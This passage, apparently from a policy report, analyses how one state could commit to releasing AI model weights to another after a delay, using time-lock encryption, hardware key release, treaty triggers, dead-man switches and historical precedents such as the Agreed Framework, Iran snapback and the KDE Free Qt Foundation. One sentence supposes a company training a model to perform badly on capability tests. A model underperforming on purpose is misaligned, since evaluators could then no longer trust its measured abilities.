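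*When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) compares such systems by how many later periods a single leak exposes. Leaking a long-lived key exposes all of them, while a leak exposes only one if the system makes a fresh key for each period. A time lock can't use fresh keys, because A has to lock M1 in month 0 under a public key that will still be in use in month 18. The League can renew its members' shares without changing that key. karmahq.xyz's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists a renewal for each quarter of 2026.

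A software flaw can do the same damage without any collusion. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes one that could have let a single dishonest member recover the whole group key. The flaw was introduced in June 2024, and the developers fixed it in February 2025, a day after a member reported it. An attack would have been obvious to other members, and McClurg is confident that nobody used the flaw on any major network. Still, it remained for eight months in code that reviewers had read line by line, and M1 would have to stay locked for 18 months.

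#### If a government steps in

A's government could order the members on its territory to stop signing. Under an 11-of-21 rule, 11 refusals would stop the beacon. That would be a conspicuous way to keep one model from B, since it would also disrupt the beacon's other users, including the storage network Filecoin. A government could instead order members to hand over their shares in secret, which would risk an early release. B's government might want that, but A has no interest in it.

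#### If the beacon shuts down

The League has already closed a network that people could use for time locks. It launched fastnet on 1 March 2023 and soon found that the network's signatures didn't comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023) reports in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the League voted to replace fastnet and that members would delete their shares of its key. Anything locked until a date after the deletion would stay locked for good. The League couldn't warn the people affected because it didn't know who they were.

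drand first planned to shut down its fastnet network in December 2023. Users eventually had until 31 October 2024 to move, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*. If A had locked a model for 18 months in May 2023, the network would have closed a few days before the lock was due to open. A could then have decided again whether to let B have the model, by choosing whether to relock the key on the new network.

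The League depends on volunteers and outside money. Protocol Labs, the company that maintained drand for four years, has moved the team into a separate firm, and the 2026 maintenance is listed as a series of grant milestones. A and B could pay for their own beacon, run by members whom both had approved and who had a duty to keep signing. But if only M1 and its successors were locked to it, shutting it down would disrupt nobody else, so A's government could order that much more easily.

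### Hardware that releases a key

A sealed chip that can test a deposit could also keep the key and release it under set conditions. The closest thing to a standard for this is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer holds encrypted weights. A program on the customer's machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, and the hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, a fingerprint of the program and a fresh key for the reply. The broker compares the statement with a policy approved by the model's builder. If they match, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open.

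A and B could add a date to the conditions, but OPAQUE designed the standard for a builder who wants to keep control. An OPAQUE executive said the standard "protects the model from the customer". The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that permission must be renewed regularly, and if it lapses, the program must stop serving the model and wipe its key. If A controlled the renewals, it could take M1 away in month 19. The broker is also effectively a custodian, and like any custodian it can refuse B in month 18.

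The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. An approved fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program that can export the weights may still do so. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such hardware, and B would have the machine in its own building for 18 months.

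A chip that worked without a broker would need a way to check the date, and B might be able to turn its clock forward. The chip could wait for a beacon's signature, but it would then be only as reliable as the beacon. It could also require the output of a verifiable delay function, a long calculation that has to run in sequence but whose answer is quick to check. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such functions certify that the work has been done but don't hide a message. Faster hardware also shortens the delay, as it does with the squaring puzzle.

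Sayadi and colleagues propose tying the delay to one particular chip. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip produce its own output for a given input, and this behaviour should be impossible to copy. A would choose an input at random, record the chip's output and derive a key from it. B would have to try inputs on the same chip, one after another, until it found the right one. Since a single search could end early by luck, the design combines many short ones. With 10,000 searches, each equally likely to end anywhere in its range, the total time would normally fall within a week of the expected 18 months, ignoring errors in the chip's outputs.

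They built a prototype to test the timing, but they say that designing a chip whose answers machine learning can't predict is still an open problem. If B could predict the chip's answers, it could search on ordinary computers. B would also lose M1 if its only chip broke.

### Proving that the right key is inside

A time lock could open on time and reveal a useless key. So B needs to know in month 0 that the lock will open after *t* squarings, that the key inside decrypts the files, and that the files contain M1.

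In 2000, Dan Boneh and Moni Naor introduced timed commitments, a method that lets B confirm, before doing the squarings, that they will lead to the value the sender committed to. The sender publishes the results after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on squarings, and proves that each follows correctly from the one before, without revealing the primes. For 710 trillion squarings, about 50 such results are enough.

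It is harder to prove what the encrypted file contains. Rivest and colleagues warned that a message could be junk even if its key was correctly shared, and they thought that proving something about the message was possible in principle but difficult. A zero-knowledge proof that one key decrypts hundreds of gigabytes into a particular model would require a very large computation.

It is probably easier to have the sealed program that tests M1 also lock it. The program would check the weights against the published hash, choose a random key, encrypt the files, lock the key and send the results to B. Its signed attestation would show that it followed these steps. With a squaring puzzle, the program would also have to erase *p* and *q*, because anyone who stole them could open the lock in a moment.

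B can verify that *t* is 710 trillion, but no proof can show how long 710 trillion squarings will take, so B still has to rely on the speed estimate.

### Advances in code-breaking

A squaring puzzle, like the widely used encryption system RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product, *n*. Anyone who factors *n* can use A's shortcut.

Factoring advanced in 2026, and AI did much of the work. In September, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips and factored RSA-896, a public challenge number of 896 bits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or 30 such chips running for a year. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes it as the second record in 16 days. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers,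 found more efficient ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Only the new factoring method matters for a time lock, and it rules out a 1,024-bit *n*.

LCS35 used a 2,048-bit number. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the subject, estimates that a number of that size is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the best known method, so factoring it would take Weis's chips about a trillion GPU-years. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, and at the end of November there were rumours that an AI laboratory had found one. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that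 somebody had broken 2,048-bit RSA. As of 5 December, nobody had shown such a break. According to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026), American agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings about "some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

A large quantum computer would break both the squaring puzzle and tlock. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of such a machine, would be enough to break 2,048-bit RSA. When drand published its *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* in May 2023, it expected tlock's encryption to stay safe for at least five years. An 18-month lock set in December 2026 would open in June 2028, just after those five years end. Breaking tlock would also be worse than breaking one puzzle, because the League's secret key would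 open every model that A had locked with tlock.

Newer mathematics is not obviously safer. Sayadi and colleagues mention time-lock puzzles based on lattices, which also underlie much of the encryption meant to survive quantum computers. But as of 1 December, a review group of 21 cryptographers had just published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography.

*Time-lock encryption* describes an alternative that doesn't depend on factoring or lattices. A forms a chain by hashing a random starting value, then repeatedly hashing the result. Suppose A runs 1,000 separate chains on 1,000 processors for 13 hours, and uses the end of each chain to encrypt the start of the next. B has to compute the chains in order, which takes 18 months on one processor of the same speed. A has to do as much computing as B, and B can still finish early with faster hardware.

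A could guard against the failure of any one lock by splitting M1's key into three shares, any two of which rebuild it, and putting one in a hash chain, one under the League's beacon and one with a custodian. B could then still open M1 if either the beacon shut down or the custodian refused to hand over its share, and breaking one lock early would reveal nothing about the key. But someone with a chip fast enough to finish the hash chain early could still open M1 before the date by also bribing the custodian.

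### What a time lock leaves for A to decide

If the lock works, A has no decision to make in month 18, even if by then it would gain more than it loses by withholding M1. A new government elected in month 12 can't keep M1 from B by refusing to act. There is no shipment to block, and A's lawyers can't argue about when the 18 months began, because the lock is already running. If the release depends on a beacon or a custodian, A still has someone to pressure, but it doesn't if B solves a puzzle on its own computers.

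The lock moves A's whole decision to month 0, when A weighs B's cooperation against the loss it expects from month 18 onwards and the risk that the lock opens early. If A doesn't like the bargain, it can still refuse to deposit the weights, lock up a weaker model or set *t* too high. B therefore has to check the deposit, and make any threats, on the day A makes it. A's export-control office also has to approve the transfer that day, since a lawyer could well treat the encrypted files as an export.

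A faces the same choice with M2 in month 12 and M3 in month 24, and each time its lead and its government may have changed. It also has to commit to releasing M1 when the model is new and testers know least about it, and perhaps nobody can halt the release after that.

A might therefore prefer to wait until month 12 and lock M1 for six months. By then M2 would be out and A would know more about M1. If B's hardware were three times as fast as expected, M1 would open in month 14 instead of month 6. But A would also have had a year to change its mind.

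## Writing a release into a treaty

A treaty can make M1 due on any date or after any event that A and B can describe, whereas a time lock can open only after a set number of squarings or once a signature is released. But somebody then has to decide whether the event has happened, and A's lawyers may use any ambiguity in the description to argue that it hasn't.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | When M1 falls due | Who certifies it | How A could dispute it |
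|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | month 18 | nobody, once both sides have written the date down | by claiming that M1 was only a preview in month 0 |
| Deployment of a successor, here M3 | month 24, if A keeps to its schedule | B can see a public launch for itself | by calling M3 an update of M2, or using it only internally |
| A measured capability, here an open model that matches M1 | roughly month 4 to month 10, depending on the tests | a testing institute | by attacking the choice of tests |
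| A finding that B has kept its side | month 18, if the inspectors have reported | an inspectorate | by accusing B of secret work, or by blocking the inspectors' appointment |

A calendar date leaves the least to argue about. A can still dispute when the 18 months began, but the two states can prevent this by having the custodian write the release date on the deposit receipt in month 0. They also don't have to agree on what "deployment" means. But a fixed date can't adjust to events, so B falls further behind if A's company speeds up.

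Tying the release to a successor keeps the gap constant. If A owes M1 on the day it deploys M3, and M2 on the day it deploys M4, B stays two generations behind however fast A's company works. This is close to the bargain in Stafford and Trager's game. But A decides when to launch a model and what to call it, so it could sell M3 as "M2.5" and claim that nothing was due. Because each launch also obliges A to release an older model, the company has a reason to keep its best model for internal work. A would gain little by stalling if the treaty added a backstop date, so that M1 falls due when A deploys M3 or in month 24, whichever comes first.

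A capability trigger could make M1 due once A has little left to lose by releasing it, for instance when an open-weight model catches up. The choice of tests could move that date by several months, since open models lag further on private test questions than on public ones. Each side would find experts to defend the tests it preferred. B would also be receiving a model about as good as one it could already download. The treaty could instead make M1 due once A's best model beat it by an agreed margin. That would be more useful to B, but A's company could hide the better model from the testers or train it to do badly on the tests. Tests may be more useful for the narrower question of whether "M2.5" is really a new model.

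A would probably most want the trigger to be a finding about B's conduct, since A is trading M1 for B's restraint. One such trigger worked in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the lifting of United Nations sanctions waited for a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. On 16 January 2016, the IAEA's director general reported that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps. The Procedure of the UN Security Council explains that submitting the report itself brought the deal into operation, so no further vote was needed for the finding to take effect.

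The IAEA could check specific changes to equipment, but inspectors would have no single event to certify that B had kept its promise not to race. The outcome may therefore depend on what the treaty requires if the inspectors issue no report. If M1 falls due only after a favourable report, A can keep M1 by blocking the report. If M1 falls due unless the inspectors have found a breach by month 17, blocking the report helps B instead. A would agree to this second rule only if it were confident that the inspectors could catch a secret programme.

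### The reactors promised to North Korea

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze the nuclear sites that could supply plutonium for bombs in exchange for technology delivered on a schedule. According to KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the American side of the deal, these sites included a working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

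In return, North Korea was to get two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003. Reactors of this type are less suited to making bomb material, and the two would have a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, also lists 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that until the first reactor was finished. The *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as replacing the energy that North Korea gave up by freezing its own reactors.

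Each side withheld something valuable until the other had done its part. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear work after much of the construction was finished but before the key nuclear components arrived. It would finish dismantling its old reactors only when the new ones were complete. The United States also pledged a formal guarantee against nuclear attack, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) describes as depending on North Korea's compliance with its inspection agreement. Linking the steps protected both governments from giving something up for nothing, but a delay in one step held up the others.

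The reactors soon fell far behind schedule. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest date for the first one, and attributes the delay to events that strained relations, above all North Korea's 1998 test of a long-range missile. Workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002.

The US Congress also made the Agreed Framework harder to carry out. The Clinton administration had signed it as a political agreement, so the Senate never voted on it. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won both houses, and many of them disliked the deal. Congress controlled the money for the oil. Funds were tight, shipments often ran late, and from late 1998 Congress made further money conditional on the president's certifying facts about North Korea's behaviour. American reactor components would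 also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress has the power to review. In early 2002, President George W. Bush declined to certify that North Korea was complying, but he waived the requirement and the oil continued.

The arrangement collapsed that autumn. In October, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied doing so. The consortium stopped delivering oil in December, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium suspended work on the new reactors at the end of 2003 and later abandoned them.

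The United States said North Korea broke the agreement by enriching uranium. North Korea said the United States had broken it first by falling years behind on the reactors, failing to normalise relations and threatening the country, which Bush had placed in an "axis of evil". The text left both accusations open to dispute. It froze plutonium facilities but covered enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to take "consistent steps" to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that ruled enrichment out. The 2003 date for the reactors was only a target, so a late reactor was not obviously a breach.

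A has fewer excuses for delay than the consortium had, because M1 already exists in month 0 and does not need to be financed or built. A's legislature could still obstruct the transfer, so B should ask in month 0 for any approval or money that the legislature controls. North Korea received oil shipments, with interruptions, for about eight years but never received a reactor. This suggests that B may do better with frequent smaller releases, such as each update of a model, than with one large release after a long wait. The evidence is thin, since oil was also far cheaper to provide than a reactor.

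### A vote that no veto could block

Deadlock stopped everything in the Agreed Framework, but drafters can also write a clause so that deadlock produces the intended result. The best-known example is in Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council passed in July 2015 to endorse the Iran deal. The Western powers wanted the old sanctions back if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

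*Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes snapback, the procedure that solved this problem.

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is another's "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
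3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

Vetoing the draft brings the sanctions back, so any one of the five permanent members could restore them. No member could protect Iran from this alone. One participant can trigger the clause by writing a letter if it believes there has been a breach, even without an inspector's finding.

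The first question was who counts as a participant. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to use the clause in August 2020. The United Nations (2020) circulated the US legal argument that the resolution named the United States as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change that. Most of the Council disagreed, and its president took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, and almost every other government carried on as before.

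France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the deal, and they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and UN officials then notified member states that the sanctions applied again.

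### Russia and China reject the result

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China could not win under the procedure, so they argued that nobody had validly started it.

*UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) examines the case made by Russia, China and Iran. The deal has its own complaints process, with up to 15 days before a joint commission, 15 before foreign ministers, 15 before an advisory board and five for a final review by the commission. The three governments say that a state must complete this process, which can take 50 days, before notifying the Council, and that the Europeans had not done so. They also say the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the trade it promised. Because Resolution 2231 had an expiry date, they hold that all the sanctions ended permanently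 on 18 October 2025. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had once used the argument about unfinished steps against Iran.

The Europeans replied that they had started the complaints process in January 2020. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) lists the letters from both sides. Sievers and Daws note that the participants had extended the time limit for that complaint indefinitely, which helps explain why the later steps never took place. At the September vote, the British representative argued more simply that the resolution required only a notification. This is the more natural reading of the paragraph on its own. The Russian and Chinese reading depends on the deal's text, which is annexed to the resolution.

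The clause formally worked as intended, but it did not ensure that states would obey the sanctions. A committee of all 15 Council members is supposed to oversee them, but it works by consensus, so a single objection can stop it from listing a smuggler or even adopting an agenda. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia and China objected in April to an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts that would investigate violations. The dispute spread to the Council's other committees. By August, none of them had an agreed chair for 2026, the longest such delay in the Council's history (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

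On 17 September 2026, the Council voted on extending the expert panel for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, but the ordinary rule allowing vetoes applied this time, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The panel had never had any members, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that its mandate was due to end on 26 September. UN officials and most of the Council consider the sanctions still in force, while Russia and China maintain that they do not exist. The United States accuses Russia of ignoring them, and an editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, repeats the charge that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. France has said it will study other ways to enforce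 the sanctions, and it could join Britain, Germany and the United States in a monitoring team outside the Council.

A release of weights would be easier to carry out than sanctions in one respect. It needs one act on one day, while sanctions work only if many states obey them every day, including states that would rather trade with Iran. If A later denied that the release was lawful, it still would not get M1 back. The number of people who must agree also matters. Two members out of 15 could paralyse a committee that worked by consensus, but if any three of five custodians could rebuild the key, B would still get M1 even if the other two took A's side.

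The dispute over the notification is a reason to prefer a trigger that nobody has to invoke. If the treaty required B to send a notice before M1 was due for release, A could argue that B had sent it too early, had skipped a meeting, or had lost the right to send it through some breach of its own. A date already written on the custodian's receipt leaves less room for such arguments.

### Vaccines promised before a pandemic

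The World Health Organization (WHO) has contracts that require companies to supply goods after an event that may not happen for decades. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. The dispute led the WHO's member states to agree in 2011 on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires companies to sign one of these contracts before they can get samples from the laboratories.

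Vaccine and antiviral makers choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can donate part of their pandemic vaccine or antiviral drugs to the WHO, reserve part of either for it at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The standard share of vaccine is 10 percent, but a company may negotiate a share between 5 and 20 percent. Companies set this share aside as they produce the vaccine, so they can't serve their richest customers first and send the WHO what is left a year later.

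The structure is similar to B's case. The company gets virus samples now, and the WHO gets a promise. No company has yet had to keep it, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed, and Covid-19 is not caused by an influenza virus. Experience with other vaccine contracts is not encouraging. In 2021, India held back exports of Covid-19 vaccine during a severe wave of infections, and the international programme COVAX went without doses it had ordered from an Indian manufacturer, even though the manufacturer may have been willing to deliver them.

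The 2009 pandemic did test the trigger, because the WHO's declaration of a pandemic that June activated vaccine contracts that several governments already had in place. When the disease proved milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of listening to advisers with ties to the manufacturers. A testing institute that decided when M1 was due for release could expect similar accusations from A.

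The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, donating at least half of that. This system is not yet operating. The member states left its details to an annex, which negotiators were to finish by May 2026. Governments can sign the agreement only after the WHO's assembly adopts the annex. Then 60 of them have to ratify it, and the manufacturers would still have to sign contracts.

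A vaccine contract can't include a deposit of the vaccine, since nobody can make it until the virus appears. M1 already exists when A makes its promise, so B can ask for a deposit and doesn't have to settle for the kind of contract the WHO had to accept.

### Leaving before the date

Many treaties let a state leave after giving notice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it said it needed to wait only the one remaining day. The other members never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid, and the Arms Control Association still describes North Korea's status under the treaty as ambiguous.

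With a similar clause, A could give notice in month 14 and leave in month 17, before M1 fell due in month 18. A longer notice period would help. If it were as long as the lag, notice in month 14 would take effect in month 32, after M1 and M2 had fallen due in months 18 and 30. But A would still avoid releasing M3. Its company deploys M3 in month 24, when the treaty binds A, but the release would not fall due until month 42, after A had left.

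The treaty should therefore require A to release every model deployed before A's withdrawal takes effect, even if the release date comes later. M3 would then still be due in month 42. The general law of treaties supports this, because leaving a treaty doesn't cancel obligations already created by carrying it out. But A's lawyers would argue that no obligation to release M3 existed until month 42, so an explicit rule is safer.

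An expiry date creates the same problem even if no state withdraws. If the treaty runs for 60 months, A's company will deploy M5 in month 48, and its release will fall due in month 66, six months after the treaty has ended. Russia and China have shown that a determined state can use an expiry date to its advantage.

A and B could sign a political agreement faster than a treaty, and A's legislature might not have to approve it. But the agreement would be a promise from A's present government and would do little to bind the next one. The United States regarded the Iran deal as a political commitment, so it had no notice period to observe when it left.

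### With and without a deposit

Suppose A has signed the treaty but its company still holds the only copies of M1. In month 18, A refuses to release the weights. The treaty makes the refusal easier to recognise, because B can point to a date and A can't pretend that the two sides had different expectations. It also gives B a lawful response. A state can generally suspend its duties under a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other, so B could resume its AI programme without itself breaking the agreement.

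That reply may be worth something to B, but B could have resumed its programme without a treaty, as North Korea restarted its reactor. B might also take A to arbitration, if both agreed to that in month 0. An award would embarrass A and could order it to pay, but the arbitrators have no copy of M1 to release. The treaty raises P, the penalty for withholding, by an amount that depends on how much A cares about its reputation and other states' reactions. If A expects M1 to give it a decisive advantage, that amount is probably too small to deter A from withholding it.

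The treaty could have more force inside A. In some countries, a treaty or the law implementing it binds companies, and courts can enforce it. A's company could then be breaking A's own law by keeping M1, and an official who wanted to block the transfer would first have to get that law changed. This takes time and makes the reversal public, though a government with a majority could do it within 18 months.

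Once the custodians hold a deposit, they are the ones who must act when the release is triggered. B no longer has to make A do anything in month 18, and to stop the release, A has to persuade enough custodians to disobey their instructions. A clear date matters much more here than in a bare promise, because it gives custodians no good-faith reason to delay. A custodian who has to decide whether M3 is a "successor" or whether B has raced in secret can delay in good faith for months.

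The treaty can also protect custodians who obey it. If the countries where they work are also parties, each can promise to exempt the release from its laws and to shield the custodian from lawsuits, as the Dutch treaty did for the banks that ran the security account under the Algiers Accords. A would then have to persuade a third country to break its promise to B. Some countries would do that for A, so it still matters where the custodians work.

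If B already holds M1 under a time lock that B can open alone, a treaty adds almost nothing to the guarantee of M1's release. A treaty is still useful for later models, because a lock on M1 cannot make A deposit them. It can set the deposit dates, define what A must hand over, and let B suspend its own obligations as soon as A misses a deposit. Models already deposited would still reach B on schedule.

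## Arrangements that release the weights when the sharer goes silent

A dead-man arrangement releases M1 when the sharer goes silent, rather than on a set date. The name comes from the handle that a train driver has to hold down, so that the brakes come on if the driver collapses.

In the running example, A would encrypt M1 in month 0 and give each of five custodians a share of the key. Every month, A would send them a message with a digital signature, which only the holder of A's signing key can produce and anyone can check. The message would include a new number chosen by the custodians, so that nobody could pass off a recorded message as a new one. If the messages stopped, the custodians would send their shares to B, which could rebuild the key from any three.

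Software could watch for the sharer's messages, but whoever runs an ordinary program can read the secrets in it. The key would still have to stay with custodians or in a sealed chip.

### What silence can and cannot trigger

A dead-man arrangement releases M1 if A stops sending messages, so each message delays the release. If the contract has no release date, A can withhold M1 forever by sending a message every month, which costs it nothing. The arrangement therefore can't replace a release date. It also adds nothing in month 18 if the custodians must release M1 then whether or not they hear from A. It helps when the release still needs something from A, such as a signature or a key share that A has kept.

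Suppose A's company goes bankrupt in month 10 and its staff leave. Nobody is left to sign the messages, so the custodians release M1. The arrangement can also work against obstruction. If a government forbids the company to deal with the custodians, or a new government simply repudiates the bargain, the messages stop and the custodians release M1. A more careful government would keep the messages going while it tried to sway the custodians.

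The arrangement also does not help against a sharer that keeps signalling but never deposits anything. The custodians could instead release the weights after a missed deposit rather than a missed message. If A deployed M3 in month 24 without depositing it, they would release M2 at once, six months early. The closest working precedent, from the software industry, works this way.

### The KDE Free Qt Foundation

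Qt is a set of ready-made parts, such as windows and buttons, that programmers use to build applications. KDE's volunteers, who make a free desktop for Linux, depended on it and feared that its owner, Trolltech, would stop publishing free versions or sell Qt to a company that would. In June 1998 the two sides set up a foundation to prevent this. KDE announced at the time that the foundation could publish Qt under the BSD licence if Trolltech stopped developing it and went 12 months without a new version.

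The BSD licence lets anyone use code in a closed commercial product. Qt's normal free licences are stricter, and Qt Group's *The KDE Free Qt Foundation* explains that the company sells a paid licence for proprietary software. If the foundation used its right to release Qt under the BSD licence, many customers would have much less reason to pay.

The current contract, KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), sets out three steps.

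1. Twelve months pass without a substantial free release, or after a paid version with no free counterpart, or after the company publishes new code without a free licence.
2. The foundation sends the company a notice that names the lapse and a date at least three months away.
3. If the lapse is still going on at that date, the foundation may publish.

The company therefore has at least 15 months to act. Each side appoints two of the four board members, and KDE says its representatives break ties, so the recipient's side decides whether the release happens. A would be unlikely to give B that power over M1, but Trolltech risked less because it had already published the code.

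According to *The KDE/Qt License History*, the original contract required a new free version at least every 12 months. That rule alone might let a hostile owner keep releasing a free version that nobody could use. The 2015 text requires bug fixes, better performance and new functions to the usual industry standard. The free edition must also include everything in the paid one, and the company can't avoid this by moving a function into another product. A contract for model weights would need similar wording to prevent a merely nominal deposit.

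Qt has had four owners since 1998, and the promise has survived each sale. KDE (2004) confirmed that Qt would still be published if a buyout or liquidation ended free releases. Under the 2015 contract, the company can't transfer the copyrights in a way that defeats the agreement unless the new owner signs it too, whereas a state can't make its next government sign anything before taking office.

### The 2020 dispute

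In January 2020 the Qt Company announced that it would reserve long-term support releases for paying customers. On 8 April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's two board members, wrote in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020) that the company, under financial pressure from the pandemic, was thinking of restricting every release to paying customers for 12 months. He said it would reconsider only in return for concessions. The company replied in *Qt and Open Source* (2020), a post on Qt's mailing list, that the online discussions did not reflect its views or plans. By September the two sides had still not agreed on a new contract, and Schmidt-Wischhöfer's *Annual Report about the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020) complained of repeated U-turns and of pressure to accept large changes at short notice.

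The existing contract allowed a 12-month delay, which KDE had been trying to negotiate away. The company kept publishing new versions such as Qt 6.2 freely, but from March 2021 it gave updates to the older 5.15 series to paying customers first. Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, read the contract as requiring the company to release a free copy of the first such update, 5.15.3, before 4 March 2022. Sundqvist (2022), in *Qt 5.15.3 Opensource released*, announced the free release for the company on 3 March. According to Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source*, the company had tagged the free version in November and kept it private until then.

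The software vendor CrystalIDEA lists the dates of 14 such updates up to November 2024. Three became free on the anniversary of the paid release, nine one day before it and two slightly earlier.

This is a good record for a repeated release with a fixed lag, although it suggests that B should expect each model on the last permitted day. Fear of the foundation can't fully explain the record, since the company could have waited about three more months before the foundation gained any right. Perhaps the company also wanted to keep the goodwill of the volunteers who contribute code. But it was giving up only fixes to an old version, and A might have far more to lose.

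The foundation appears never to have used its right. KDE's history of the foundation mentions no such release, and KDE (2025) listed "No news is good news" among the year's lessons. Schumacher, in *Protecting against proprietary re-licensing with a community contract*, credits the contract with giving the community a place in negotiations through several changes of owner. He has represented the foundation, so he is not neutral, but the record of the updates fits his account.

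The 2025 report also mentions that the foundation had recovered access to its bank account with help from Qt Group employees. An institution that waits decades for a lapse can easily lose a password or a signatory. Custodians of M1 should rehearse the release every few months with a dummy key.

Using the right wouldn't necessarily deliver what the company was withholding. The right covers free editions, code that the company has published, and contributions from outside developers. It probably doesn't cover a private update written by the company's own staff, although the foundation could ask a Norwegian court to enforce the contract. The foundation can certainly give away the older code on easier terms and hurt the company's sales. In the running example, B would respond to A's refusal to hand over M3 by publishing M1 and M2, which B already had.

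### The Business Source License

MariaDB, a database company, created a licence that opens the code by a set date, so it needs neither a signal nor a foundation to watch for one. SPDX's text of the *Business Source License 1.1* lets anyone copy and modify the code immediately, but restricts its use in live systems. The company names a Change Date for each version, and an open-source licence takes over on that date or four years after publication, whichever comes first. In an early example, recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Business Source License 1.0*, MariaDB set a Change Date of 1 January 2019 for version 2.0 of its program MaxScale. Until then, use was free only for applications with fewer than three database servers.

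MariaDB's *Trust and legal* describes the license change as automatic. The company doesn't have to send anything on the day, and the new terms would apply even if it had gone bankrupt the week before.

This works only because the source code is public from the start, as MariaDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Users already have the files, and the date changes what they may lawfully do with them. A similar licence for M1 would permit B to use the weights in month 18, but B wouldn't have them. A could send B readable weights in month 0 and forbid their use until month 18, but B could run them immediately, and A probably couldn't find a court able to stop B.

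### Insurance files and Perimeter

Two famous dead man's switches were meant as threats. In July 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file named "insurance". That December its founder, Julian Assange, said that more than 100,000 people had encrypted copies of its archive, and that key parts would come out automatically if something happened to the organisation.

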